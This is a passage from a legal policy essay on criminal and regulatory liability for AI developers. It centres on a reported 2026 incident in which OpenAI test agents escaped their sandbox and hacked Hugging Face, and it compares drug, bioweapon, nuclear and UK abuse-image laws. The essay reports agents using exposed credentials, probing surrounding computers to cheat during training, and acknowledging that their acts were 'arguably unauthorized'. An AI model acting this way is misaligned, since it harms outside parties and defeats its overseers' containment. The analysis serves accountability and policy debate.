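The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and thereby obtain information or cause damage. If an OpenAI employee had done what the agents did, the case would be straightforward.

Cohen and colleagues think a prosecution is possible anyway. One of the Act's offences requires only that the defendant *recklessly* caused damage, and they argue that a company takes an obvious risk if it turns off a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit flaws and leaves it a link to the outside. OpenAI published the June warnings three weeks after they wrote this, and those warnings strengthen the charge of recklessness.

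However, recklessness in this offence applies only to the damage, and the prosecutor must first prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* makes this point and concludes that there is nobody to charge. The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite do not solve the problem, because both defendants meant to reach the machines in question, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents away from them. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a program that spread across the early internet and did far more damage than he expected, but he had written it to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a carmaker deliberately sent a software update to customers' cars.

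An American company is criminally liable for the acts and intentions of its employees and other human representatives. The standard restatement of American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. A court would have to change that rule to accept a prosecutor's argument that the AI agents supplied the intent, even though their recorded reasoning would be vivid evidence. One agent wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized."

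The rule in *Fagan* does not help either. The driver in that case learned that his car was on the constable's foot while it was still there. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, a week after the main intrusion. The result would be different if managers had found out on 12 July and let the agents continue.

Commentators disagree even about whether OpenAI was reckless. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that removing a model's guardrails is standard practice in this kind of test, and that OpenAI clearly meant to contain the model. Senator Hawley called both the test and the company's response "reckless" in a letter quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Above the Law's argument is a good answer to the complaint that OpenAI tested without guardrails, but a weaker defence of the decision of 27 June, because a company that deliberately removes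 one layer of protection has more reason to act when the other fails.

President Trump ordered the Justice Department in June 2026 to prioritise hacking cases involving AI agents, but an executive order cannot remove an element of a crime. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in mid-October that nobody had brought criminal charges, although California's attorney general had opened an inquiry. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence. Such an offence would cover the July incident only if "release" included letting a system escape.

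### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded by proposing the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the 1986 Act to close the gap. Accounts of the bill's status differ. Graham described it on 1 October as introduced, while Murphy's press release of the same day, carried by Targeted News Service, said the senators had "announced" it.

The bill would create criminal and civil liability for two kinds of defendant. The fullest summary is in a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), and Mills gives a similar one.

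| Defendant | Prohibited act | Fault element |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of an agent | Running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss | Knowledge |
| Developer of an agent | Failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |

Both state attorneys general and the federal government could bring cases, including for attempt and conspiracy. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley said the bill would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and Murphy said executives could go to prison. If the bill keeps the 1986 Act's penalty scale, a first offence of recklessly causing damage would carry up to five years in prison where losses reach $5,000.

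In these summaries, the rule for operators oddly uses "recklessly" to describe the agent. Software has no state of mind that a criminal court can assess, so the word must refer to a person, and the bill should specify who. A workable version would punish an operator who runs an agent while aware of a serious and unjustified risk that it will break into someone else's computer.

The rule for developers is stricter than Hawley's own description. He spoke of "reckless" design, but "had reason to know" is the language of negligence, which would let a court imprison a manager who never thought about the danger. The distinction would hardly matter in this case, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and so knew they might be good at it. The trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI's own technical report offers some evidence against it, concluding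 that the guardrails used in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had a good reason to stop those guardrails from blocking the agents during a test of their abilities, but less reason to stop them from raising an alarm.

Drafters should settle whether the developer's crime under the bill requires a hacking incident. If failing to install safeguards is enough, the crime would be an endangerment offence and could be complete before any agent escapes, perhaps during training. If the crime also requires a hacking incident, as the press release's reference to liability "for hacking incident[s]" suggests, nobody is guilty until an agent gets into someone's computer. Under that reading, OpenAI would have committed no crime on 8 May, when an agent in a training run first tried to get past the server and failed.

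At the Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm agreed that having to prove intent can limit hacking law, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Strict liability would suit a civil claim by Hugging Face, which could recover its costs without investigating OpenAI's management. It would be a harsh basis for a prison sentence, because it would treat a company that took every known precaution the same as one that took none.

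### Testing under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not depend on anyone's intent to hack, but most of its duties apply only once a model is placed on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, except for "testing in real world conditions". MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the Act should be updated to cover models still in testing.

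The argument for the exemption is strongest for the research model, because OpenAI never placed it on the market and did not plan to. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The exception for real-world testing probably does not change this, because Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI was trying to run a simulation, although its agents left the simulated environment.

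The opposite argument is that if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, the July tests on it did not come before its placement there, so the exemption's wording does not cover them. The same would be true of any Claude model in Anthropic's tests that was already on sale. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the models' "development" as well as their use, and to protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's guidelines treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life.

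This second argument is convincing for models already on the market. For the research model, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI was already using it in a way that counts as placing it on the market, such as running an essential part of a service for customers. An experimental model in a hacking test does not seem to qualify. The Act may therefore apply to the model that played the smaller part in the attack but not to the one that led it.

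Timing is also an obstacle, because the Commission could not impose fines for breaching Article 55 until 2 August 2026, after the July incidents. The duties themselves have applied since August 2025. The companies could object on this ground to a fine for earlier conduct, but not to one for a failure that continued into August. The fines are administrative, and under Article 101 the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence is much easier to prove here than an intent to hack.

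The two companies had briefed the Commission by the end of July, according to Foo (2026). In October, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cited a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office was investigating both companies. In the latest account, dated 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. Fines could reach 3% of annual sales.

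### An earlier trigger or a trigger based on harm

The incident is strong evidence against relying on a release offence alone, because a model that its developer never meant to release harmed an outside company. The danger can also appear during training itself. On 26 May, in a training exercise unrelated to the July attack, agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computers became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour.

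However, this does not mean that starting to train the model should have been a crime. OpenAI could not have listed the unknown flaws in advance, and nothing it has published suggests that anyone foresaw how the agents would cooperate. The evidence of fault begins in late May, by which time people at the company had seen agents get around its controls. That evidence supports a duty to contain and monitor capable agents throughout training and testing, and possibly a crime of knowingly carrying on after containment has failed.

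A trigger based on harm would have made the prosecutor's job easier, because there was a victim, a date and a detailed record of what the agents did. It would also spare developers whose tests hurt nobody. But it works only if someone discovers the harm. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into another company, and Anthropic might never have found its own three cases if OpenAI had not disclosed the break-in. A law that punishes only harm also gives a company some reason not to search its records. A duty to monitor tests and report escapes would counter that, and an inspector could check whether a company was complying before anything went wrong.

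Harm also depends partly on luck. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July would have been just as careless, or as defensible, if the agents had found nothing useful at Hugging Face, or if they had run the destructive commands they only simulated. Criminal law often punishes the same carelessness more severely when someone gets hurt, as it does with dangerous driving. A legislature could likewise set a modest penalty for continuing a test after containment has failed and a heavier one if the agents then cause serious damage.

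Either crime would need to allow for good-faith testing. The British institute's agents also acted against real people and organisations, so a broad offence of operating a dangerous agent could lead to its staff being prosecuted, as well as the developers whose models they check.

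## Manufacture and distribution as separate crimes in drug law

Drug laws are the most familiar laws that punish making a dangerous product separately from supplying it. In the United States, someone who makes methamphetamine commits a serious federal crime even if nobody buys it. Supporters of early liability for AI developers can reasonably ask why an unsafe training run should be treated differently. One difference is that a drug prosecutor almost never has to prove that the drug is dangerous.

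### The American and British offences

The main U.S. federal drug statute is the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. Section 841(a) of title 21 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly or intentionally "manufacture, distribute, or dispense" a controlled substance, or to possess one with intent to do so, except as the Act authorises. Controlled substances are the drugs, and some of their ingredients, listed in five official schedules. Manufacture and distribution are separate crimes, so a person can be guilty of either one alone, and a chemist who makes a drug and sells it commits both.

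Section 802 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code defines both manufacturing and distributing broadly. Manufacturing includes preparing, processing, packaging and relabelling a drug. Distributing includes an attempted transfer, so a sale that falls through can still be a completed distribution offence. S. 5616, the lapsed Romney bill, had no equivalent provision for a company caught just before a prohibited release.

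Manufacturing also includes production, which the Act defines as including *planting* a controlled crop. A grower can therefore commit the offence before the plant contains any usable drug, which is fair because the grower knows what the seed will become. This is the closest drug law comes to a crime of starting a training run.

Several further offences apply before anyone has made a drug. The prison terms in the table are for a first offence.

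| Offence | Prohibited act | Fault element | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture, § 841(a) | Making or processing a controlled substance | Knowledge or intent | Life for large amounts |
| Distribution, § 841(a) | Transferring it, or trying to | Knowledge or intent | Same scale |
| Possession with intent, § 841(a) | Having it | Knowledge, plus intent to make or supply drugs | Same scale |
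| Listed chemicals, § 841(c) | Having or supplying an ingredient | Intent to make a drug, or knowledge or "reasonable cause to believe" that someone will | 20 years, or 10 for less important chemicals |
| Equipment, § 843 | Having or supplying equipment or materials | Knowledge, intent or reasonable cause to believe | 4 years, or 10 if the aim is methamphetamine |
| Attempt, § 846 | A substantial step towards one of these offences | Intent | Same as the completed offence |
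| Endangering life, § 858 | Creating a substantial risk to life while illegally making a drug, trying to, or moving materials for it | None stated for the risk | 10 years |

Making and supplying carry the same penalties, which depend on the drug and its weight. For a kilogram of a mixture containing heroin, a first offender faces between ten years and life for either. If someone dies from using the drug, the minimum rises to twenty years for the maker as well as the dealer. A few provisions apply only to supply, such as the one that treats giving away a small amount of marijuana as simple possession.

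Britain separates the offences in much the same way. Section 4 of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 creates one offence of producing a controlled drug and another of supplying it, and section 5 covers possession and possession with intent to supply. For Class A drugs such as heroin, the maximum sentence is life for production, supply or possession with intent to supply, but seven years for possession alone. Being "concerned in" someone else's production is also an offence. An AI version of that rule could cover a manager who directs a training run but does not operate the computers.

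Neither country treats making a drug as a lesser crime than selling it. Copying this for AI would probably be a mistake. A person who has made a kilogram of heroin has little reason to keep it, but a company that discovers its model is dangerous may well decide not to release it. If the company already faced the maximum penalty for making the model, the law would give it less reason to withhold it.

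Sentencing by weight does not transfer well to AI either. The number of doses rises roughly in proportion to the weight of heroin, but a model's danger does not rise in proportion to the compute used to train it. Quantity also means little once a model exists, because anyone with one copy of its weights can make any number more.

### A laboratory that has produced nothing

When police find a laboratory before it has produced anything, prosecutors can charge attempted manufacture. The Ninth Circuit's *Controlled Substance—Attempted Distribution or Manufacture*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, requires proof of the usual elements of an attempt, intent and a substantial step, and also proof that the defendant knew the drug was a controlled substance. Under the U.S. Code's *Attempt and conspiracy* (2024), an attempt carries the same penalties as the completed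 crime, including, since a 1988 amendment, the minimum sentences.

A person can be convicted of attempting to manufacture a drug without having assembled a working laboratory. In 2006, drug agents searched the home of Diana Piesak, a pharmacy student in Massachusetts, and found chemicals, glassware and two hot plates, but no ecstasy. She had not broken the seals on the chemicals or set up a working laboratory, and she had thrown some of the ingredients away. A jury convicted her of attempted manufacture, and she received 18 months in prison. In *United States of America v. Diana Piesak*, Judge Howard (2008), writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction.

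The court relied on four kinds of evidence. Piesak had at one point possessed every necessary chemical, and she still had enough of one raw material for 800 to 1,600 doses. She had a binder of nearly 100 pages of instructions, which she had marked up. She had also tested her equipment and complained to a supplier that a hot plate did not get hot enough. Finally, she admitted that she meant to make the drug, saying that she had tried ecstasy, enjoyed it and wanted to make her own. The prosecutor did not need to show that she planned to sell any. A crime of manufacture can therefore cover someone who intends to keep the product, much as an AI offence could cover a model built only for internal use.

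Other courts have drawn similar lines. In *State v Sheikh* (2001), a Kansas court thought that buying a recipe might not be an attempt by itself, but that obtaining the chemicals and trying to meet the chemist for instruction was. In *State of Washington v Wayne A. Houser*, the Washington Court of Appeals upheld a conviction over the defendant's argument that nobody had shown he took the first step in the chemical process.

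A conviction for attempted manufacture can fail for lack of evidence of purpose, as a Missouri case shows. Police followed Dennis O'Brien from a shop where he had bought drain cleaner. In his car they found the drain cleaner, paint thinner, a pressurised tank and bottles of the decongestants ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, all useful for making methamphetamine. A jury convicted him of attempted manufacture and of possessing ephedrine with intent to make the drug. Judge Spinden (1999), in *State of Missouri, Respondent, v. Dennis Max O'Brien, Appellant*, reversed both convictions because every item had a lawful use and the state had not shown that O'Brien planned to make the drug or knew how.

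Just before day 0 of the example run, the company resembles Piesak in some ways. It has the chips, and its staff have studied the methods and tested their equipment in small trial runs. But the same is true of every frontier developer, including one whose model will never hurt anyone. If the crime is making a *dangerous* model, the company's preparations are as ambiguous as O'Brien's shopping.

A prosecutor would need evidence like Piesak's binder, such as a training plan aimed at the forbidden ability. Such a plan could exist, since post-training often rewards success in a chosen field. A company's plan to reward its model for designing pathogens, for example, would supply much of the prosecution's evidence. In the example run, however, the hacking ability was unexpected, so no such plan exists.

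The result would be different if the crime were training a very large model *without a licence*. The regulator's register would show that the company had no licence, and prosecutors could charge an attempt before the first weight update, without asking what the model would be able to do.

### Why drug prosecutors need no forecast

At a typical heroin trial, a chemist testifies that the powder is heroin, and the jury never considers whether heroin is dangerous. Legislators and officials decided that before the arrest, and their decision applies to every batch because heroin is always the same substance.

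Officials cannot put a frontier model on a list of prohibited products before it exists. They could test a finished model and prohibit it by name, as S. 5616 proposed, and the prohibition would then resemble a drug schedule. A prosecutor could charge anyone who kept, retrained or released the model and would not have to prove again that it was dangerous. But the listing would come too late to support a charge for starting the training run, and officials would learn little from it about the company's next model.

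Chemistry also makes a drug laboratory's output predictable. In *U.S. v. Havens*, a defendant who had pleaded guilty to attempting to make methamphetamine asked the court to sentence him only for the traces of finished drug that police had found. A federal appeals court refused and approved an estimate of how much his chemicals could have yielded with the missing ingredients and equipment.

Such estimates can be wrong. In *People v. Dorsey*, an Illinois case in the case.law collection, a jury found that the defendant intended to make between 30 and 150 grams of a substance containing methamphetamine. He argued that the pills he was carrying could not have produced that much, and the appeal court reduced his conviction. Even there, the dispute was about quantity, not about which drug the ingredients would produce.

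For a training run, the uncertainty is about what the model will be able to do, so a criminal sentence based on the model the company *would have* trained would rest on much weaker evidence than the estimate in *Havens*.

Drug law also benefits because people rarely have an innocent reason to make a scheduled drug without permission. The few who do, such as drug companies and researchers, can get permission in advance. Under section 822 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, anyone who makes a controlled substance, or proposes to, must register with the Attorney General every year, separately for each principal place of business. Registered makers may manufacture the drug within the limits of their registration, and the Attorney General may inspect their premises.

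Unlike licensed drug makers, lawful AI developers are not a small exception to a general ban. Frontier models write software and answer medical questions for huge numbers of people, and the training run that produces a hacking ability also produces these useful ones. A legislature can ban unlicensed heroin without worrying about what society will lose, but a ban on large training runs would deprive society of useful models even if it also prevented a disaster.

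Licensing could still work for AI, and it is the part of drug law that transfers best. Regulators could inspect a licensed company's security before day 0, and prosecutors could charge an unlicensed company without predicting anything. The charter in the Sanders–Casar bill would be such a licence.

In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), doctors accused of illegal prescribing said they had believed their prescriptions were proper. The Supreme Court held that once a defendant produces evidence of being authorised, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew or intended that the conduct was unauthorised. If Congress worded an AI offence the same way, a manager at a licensed company who honestly misread the licence would probably not be guilty.

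The long sentences for unlicensed drug manufacture would be harder to copy for unlicensed AI training. Someone who makes heroin without a licence has produced a drug whose dangers are well known. A company that trains a harmless model without a licence has evaded inspection, which deserves some punishment, but a decade in prison would be disproportionate.

### When the drug is not on the list

Drug law is much less simple when someone sells a new substance. In the 1980s, chemists were altering scheduled drugs slightly to produce legal substitutes, and Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Under the Act, courts treat an unlisted substance as a schedule I drug, the most restricted kind, if it is an "analogue" of a schedule I or II drug and the seller intends people to consume it. To show that a substance is an analogue, prosecutors usually have to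 prove that its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of the listed drug, and either that it has a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system or that the defendant claimed or intended that it would.

These are questions for a jury, and experts can disagree about them. According to a legal annotation on the drug-information website Erowid, a federal court in Colorado refused in *United States v. Forbes* (1992) to apply the definition to a substance called AET. The court found it too vague in those circumstances to give fair warning or protect effectively against arbitrary enforcement. Other courts have mostly upheld the definition.

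The Supreme Court considered the fault element in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces. Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", a type of recreational drug, to a video shop in Virginia. He compared them to cocaine, but often labelled them "not for human consumption". The Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury that it need not find that McFadden knew either that the powders were controlled or the features that made them analogues.

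The Court described two ways to prove knowledge. A prosecutor can show that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even if they did not know what it was, or that the defendant knew the specific features that make it an analogue, even if they had never heard of the 1986 Act. McFadden also argued that the law was too vague, but the Court found it clear and added that a fault element reduces vagueness.

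Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. He doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough, because a person can know what a substance is without knowing that it is controlled. He named two cough suppressants that people also take recreationally and asked readers which one was a controlled substance.

The managers in the example run could have either kind of knowledge. If an official has prohibited the model and they have received the decision, they know its legal status. If they read the test result on day 60, they know a feature that could make the model illegal. On day 0 they know neither, so an offence that followed *McFadden* would not cover the decision to start the run.

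Britain's later Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the production and supply of almost any substance that affects the mind, with exemptions for alcohol, caffeine, medicines and some others. The maximum sentence is seven years, compared with life for producing a Class A drug. The producer must know or suspect that the substance has such an effect, and must either intend to take it for that effect or know, or be reckless about whether, someone else is likely to. An AI offence with the same fault element could apply from a similar date, day 60, when managers have reason to suspect the model's hacking ability.

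Analogue law suggests a way to handle a prohibited model that its developer retrains for a week and renames, a problem that S. 5616 left open. A statute could treat a model as prohibited if it derives from the prohibited weights and has roughly the same dangerous abilities. Investigators could compare the two models' weights and test their abilities, because both versions would exist by then. This rule would work badly for a model that a rival trained from scratch, because two models with nearly identical designs can have very different abilities.

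Congress has also listed whole families of drugs in advance. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) placed fentanyl-related substances in schedule I as a class. The class had been under temporary control since February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law*, in the drug-policy magazine Filter, objects that some members of the class are weaker than fentanyl and that listing them together relieves prosecutors of part of their burden of proof.

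A threshold of 10^26 operations works similarly for AI. It covers models that nobody has made yet, whether or not they would be dangerous, and the prosecutor only has to prove that a model is over the threshold, not that it is dangerous. Filter's objection is more serious for AI than for fentanyl, because the threshold would cover most of the industry's most valuable products. A compute threshold is therefore a poor way to decide which models to ban, though it is a reasonable way to decide who needs a licence.

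### Ingredients, equipment and dangerous laboratories

Compute resembles the chemicals used to make drugs, because a developer must obtain large amounts of it before making a frontier model. Section 841(c) of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to supply a listed chemical while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use it to make a drug illegally. Section 843 has a similar rule for equipment, including flasks, pill presses and empty gelatin capsules.

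These offences are easier to prove than attempt because a supplier who had good reason to expect illegal use can be guilty without wanting the customer to succeed. Courts disagree about how close "reasonable cause to believe" must come to actual knowledge. A federal appeals court explained in *U.S. v. Hyde* that an earlier version of the listed-chemical rule made conduct that would otherwise be an attempt a separate crime.

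Congress has also widened the equipment offence. Before 1993, it covered a few named items and equipment that someone had "specially designed or modified" for making drugs. It now covers anything that someone *may* use for that purpose, so often only the defendant's state of mind distinguishes the crime from lawful conduct, such as a chemistry teacher's. The same would be true of AI chips, which have many uses besides training dangerous models.

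A cloud company could therefore hardly be guilty merely for renting chips to a developer whose model turned out to be dangerous, because it would know no more than the developer did when training began. If large training runs required a licence, the company could ask to see one, and a crime of knowingly supplying compute for an unlicensed run would be fair and easy to understand.

The size of an order would be less revealing for compute than it is for chemicals. Section 802 requires the Attorney General to consider the quantities normally used for lawful purposes when setting the amount at which sales of a listed chemical become subject to record-keeping and reporting rules. An unusually large order may then suggest a drug laboratory. The largest orders for compute come from well-known companies building lawful products, so a large order would suggest only that the buyer needs a licence.

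Drug law also punishes people who deliberately stay below such limits. Buying or selling a listed chemical in small batches to avoid the paperwork is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Sanders–Casar summary refers only to attempts to "circumvent" the ban or the pause. A drafter could borrow drug law's more precise wording and make it an offence to divide a training run into smaller ones with intent to avoid the threshold.

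Section 858 addresses a different danger, the laboratory itself, where chemicals can catch fire or poison the neighbours whether or not the drug ever reaches a customer. The section, titled *Endangering human life while illegally manufacturing controlled substance* in the U.S. Code, punishes anyone who creates a substantial risk to human life while illegally making a drug or transporting the materials for it, even if nobody is hurt.

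The July 2026 OpenAI incident involved this kind of danger, since the testing itself caused the harm. But section 858 applies only to people whose manufacturing is already illegal, and OpenAI was allowed to train and test its models. The section also covers only risks to human life, whereas the agents damaged computers.

An AI version would have to make up for both differences. It could apply to a developer that knowingly breaks a legal duty to contain its models during training or testing, and so creates a serious risk to people or essential computer systems. It should also require proof that the managers were aware of the risk, a requirement that section 858 does not state. The jury would then have to decide how dangerous the company's activity was at the time, without predicting what the finished model could do. That activity might include running hacking agents on a network that had already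 failed to contain them.

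## Image generators, weapons and modified organisms: other laws on making and releasing

Drug law can punish manufacture without a forecast of harm because officials have already listed the drug. Other laws that separate making from releasing rely less on lists. Britain's new offence on AI image generators and American law on biological weapons depend mainly on the maker's purpose. British and European law on genetically modified organisms requires containment from the start of the work and separate permission for release.

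### Models made to produce abuse images

Britain has already outlawed making one kind of AI model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" images of child sexual abuse, or for facilitating their creation. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence covers a model's weights and probably a small file that modifies someone else's model. Making and supplying both carry a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

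The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes how offenders make the models that the law targets. They train ordinary image models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. Earlier law banned the images but not the specialised models.

The prosecutor must prove the purpose for which the defendant made the model, but not that anyone used it or that harm was likely. The section does not require the model to work well either, so a model whose fine-tuning failed might still count as a thing adapted for that purpose. Nobody has to forecast the model's risks, because a tool built for child abuse has no benefits to weigh against them. Evidence of the purpose is also available early, in the training images, the instructions and any advertisements.

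The crime is complete once the adapted model exists, which may be within hours of the start of training. English law also punishes attempts that go beyond mere preparation, and starting to train a model on abuse images would probably qualify. Prosecutors could therefore act soon after training begins.

One defence protects people who possessed or supplied the thing if they can prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. The defence does not cover making, which is logical because someone can store or pass on a file without knowing what it is, but a person who makes something for a purpose knows that purpose.

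If possessing a dangerous AI model were a crime, a company could avoid guilty knowledge by not testing its models. The same defence would solve this problem, because managers who ignored warning signs could not prove that they had no cause to suspect the danger. But it also puts the burden of proof on the accused, which is easier to accept for people who trade in specialised abuse tools than for an engineer whose employer stores thousands of checkpoints.

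When a company commits the offence, its directors and managers are also guilty if they consented or connived, which roughly means that they agreed to it or knew about it and let it happen, but not if they were only careless.

### Commencement and testing

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but section 72 was not yet in force in late August, when the official online text still marked it as "prospective". Under section 255, the section 72 offence begins in England and Wales only when the Secretary of State makes regulations to start it. A first group of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June, and the law firm DWF, in its briefing for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), expected the government to bring in others in stages.

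The offence has defences for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. A developer that checks whether its own product can generate abuse images might rely on the first defence, but would have to prove it in court. It might also break older laws against making the images. The UK Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025) acknowledges that the law blocks companies from such tests or exposes them to significant legal risk. As a result, they cannot find out when their safeguards fail.

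Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, is meant to fix this. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that create a defence for authorised testers, set conditions and make breaking those conditions a crime punishable by a fine. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. But the section protects nobody until ministers have made the regulations and authorised a particular tester. An offence based on what a frontier model can do would need a working exemption from its first day, because otherwise developers could break the law by testing for dangerous capabilities.

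### Why purpose does not carry over to general-purpose models

The UK government says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Section 72 contains no general exemption for them, so their protection comes from the words "for use for", because a company whose ordinary image model can produce abuse images has not made the model for that use.

The same words would protect the company in the example run. It built its model to do useful work, and the hacking result on day 60 does not change what the model is for. Managers may know that some customers will misuse it, and English juries can sometimes infer that a person intended a result they foresaw as virtually certain. But it would be hard to argue that the company made the model *for* hacking because a few of its millions of users will hack with it.

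A legislature could instead ban any model that can do serious damage, whatever its purpose. The prosecutor would then have to prove what the model can do and how much that matters, which a purpose test does not require.

A purpose requirement would work better against people who modify frontier models after release. Someone might download an open-weight model and train it on pathogen data to plan an attack. An offence of adapting a model for use in making weapons would cover this person. It would also cover a developer that deliberately trained a model to have the forbidden ability, but not one that recklessly produced a model with that ability.

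### Biological weapons

Section 175 of title 18, set out in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), punishes anyone who knowingly "develops, produces, stockpiles" or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison, including for an attempt or conspiracy. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines "for use as a weapon" to include developing or possessing an agent or toxin for anything other than protective, research or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory can therefore grow a bacterium for a vaccine without committing the crime, but would commit it by growing the same bacterium for an attack.

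Prosecutors do not have to show that the weapon works. In January 2014, a jury convicted two Georgia men, Ray Adams and Samuel Crump, of conspiring to make the poison ricin and of possessing a toxin for use as a weapon. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the ricin was still in the castor beans, where it occurs naturally. Both men received ten years in prison, according to the Department of Justice.

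In *United States v. Samuel J. Crump* (2015), Crump appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, arguing that the law had not given him fair notice, but the court upheld his conviction. A passage in emptywheel's *In Dismissing Ricin Charge Against White Supremacist, Judge Throws Enforcement of Bioterrorism* shows that the court relied on his both having the beans and knowing how to extract the poison. His intention to kill people with the poison completed the crime.

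A person can be convicted of an attempt even if no toxin was involved. A New York man named Le tried to buy ricin online, and the FBI sent him a sham shipment, which he collected wearing latex gloves. The Department of Justice announced that he was sentenced to 16 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2018, and Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Affirms Conviction Under Biological Weapons Act* explains that the weapon element is met unless the buyer wanted the toxin for research or another peaceful purpose.

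A frontier developer nearly always has a peaceful purpose, so a direct copy of section 175(a) would rarely apply to one. Section 175(b), which Congress added in 2001, looks more promising. It carries up to ten years in prison for possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify, and the prosecutor need not prove any plan to attack. An AI version could require a developer to justify keeping a copy of a model without its safeguards. OpenAI would have had a justification in July 2026, because it had turned off its safeguards to measure what its models could do. For an ordinary commercial model, the jury would have to decide how much danger the product's usefulness justifies.

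Congress has also created two kinds of offence that do not depend on purpose. One, in section 175b, punishes knowing possession of a listed agent without the required registration by up to five years in prison. Like a drug schedule, this offence relies on a list, and a drafting error can leave a dangerous agent out. Emptywheel describes how a judge dismissed a ricin charge because of a gap in the statutory definition. Congress rewrote the relevant wording in 2019.

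The other is section 175c, on the smallpox virus, which forbids anyone to produce, engineer or possess it except under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The minimum sentence is 25 years. Hardly anyone needs smallpox, so Congress gave up little by banning it. The ban also covers derivatives that contain more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence, much as an AI law might cover a prohibited model that someone retrains and renames. But in 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended repealing the section, partly because harmless relatives of smallpox share so much of its sequence that scientists could not be sure what the section covered.

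### Nuclear weapons and nuclear plants

The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* forbids anyone outside the government's own programme to "participate in the development of" an atomic weapon. It has no exception for peaceful purposes, but its definition of an atomic weapon depends on purpose. The device must use atomic energy, and its principal purpose must be to serve as, or help develop, a weapon, a prototype or a test device. A prototype therefore counts even if it would never explode. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly took part in developing such a device, and can charge an attempt or conspiracy if no device exists yet.

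The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets the sentence at 25 years to life. The Sanders–Casar bill's sponsors compare its 20-year maximum to nuclear penalties, but it is below that 25-year minimum.

Prosecutions for developing atomic weapons are very rare. The Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos Charged with Transmitting Classified Nuclear Weapons Data* (2010) announced charges against a physicist, Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, and his wife for conspiring to take part in developing a bomb for Venezuela, after they dealt with someone they believed to be a Venezuelan official. *Former Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory Plead Guilty*, also from the Department, reports that they pleaded guilty to charges of passing on secret data, keeping or converting government material, and lying to investigators. So the case never tested how far a project must go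 before someone has taken part in developing a weapon.

American law treats nuclear plants differently, and they are a closer parallel to frontier AI because most of them are useful. A company needs a licence to build or operate a reactor or a plant that produces nuclear material. Anyone who wilfully builds or operates one without a licence faces up to ten years in prison, even if the aim is to generate electricity. The maximum rises to life if the offender intended to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation.

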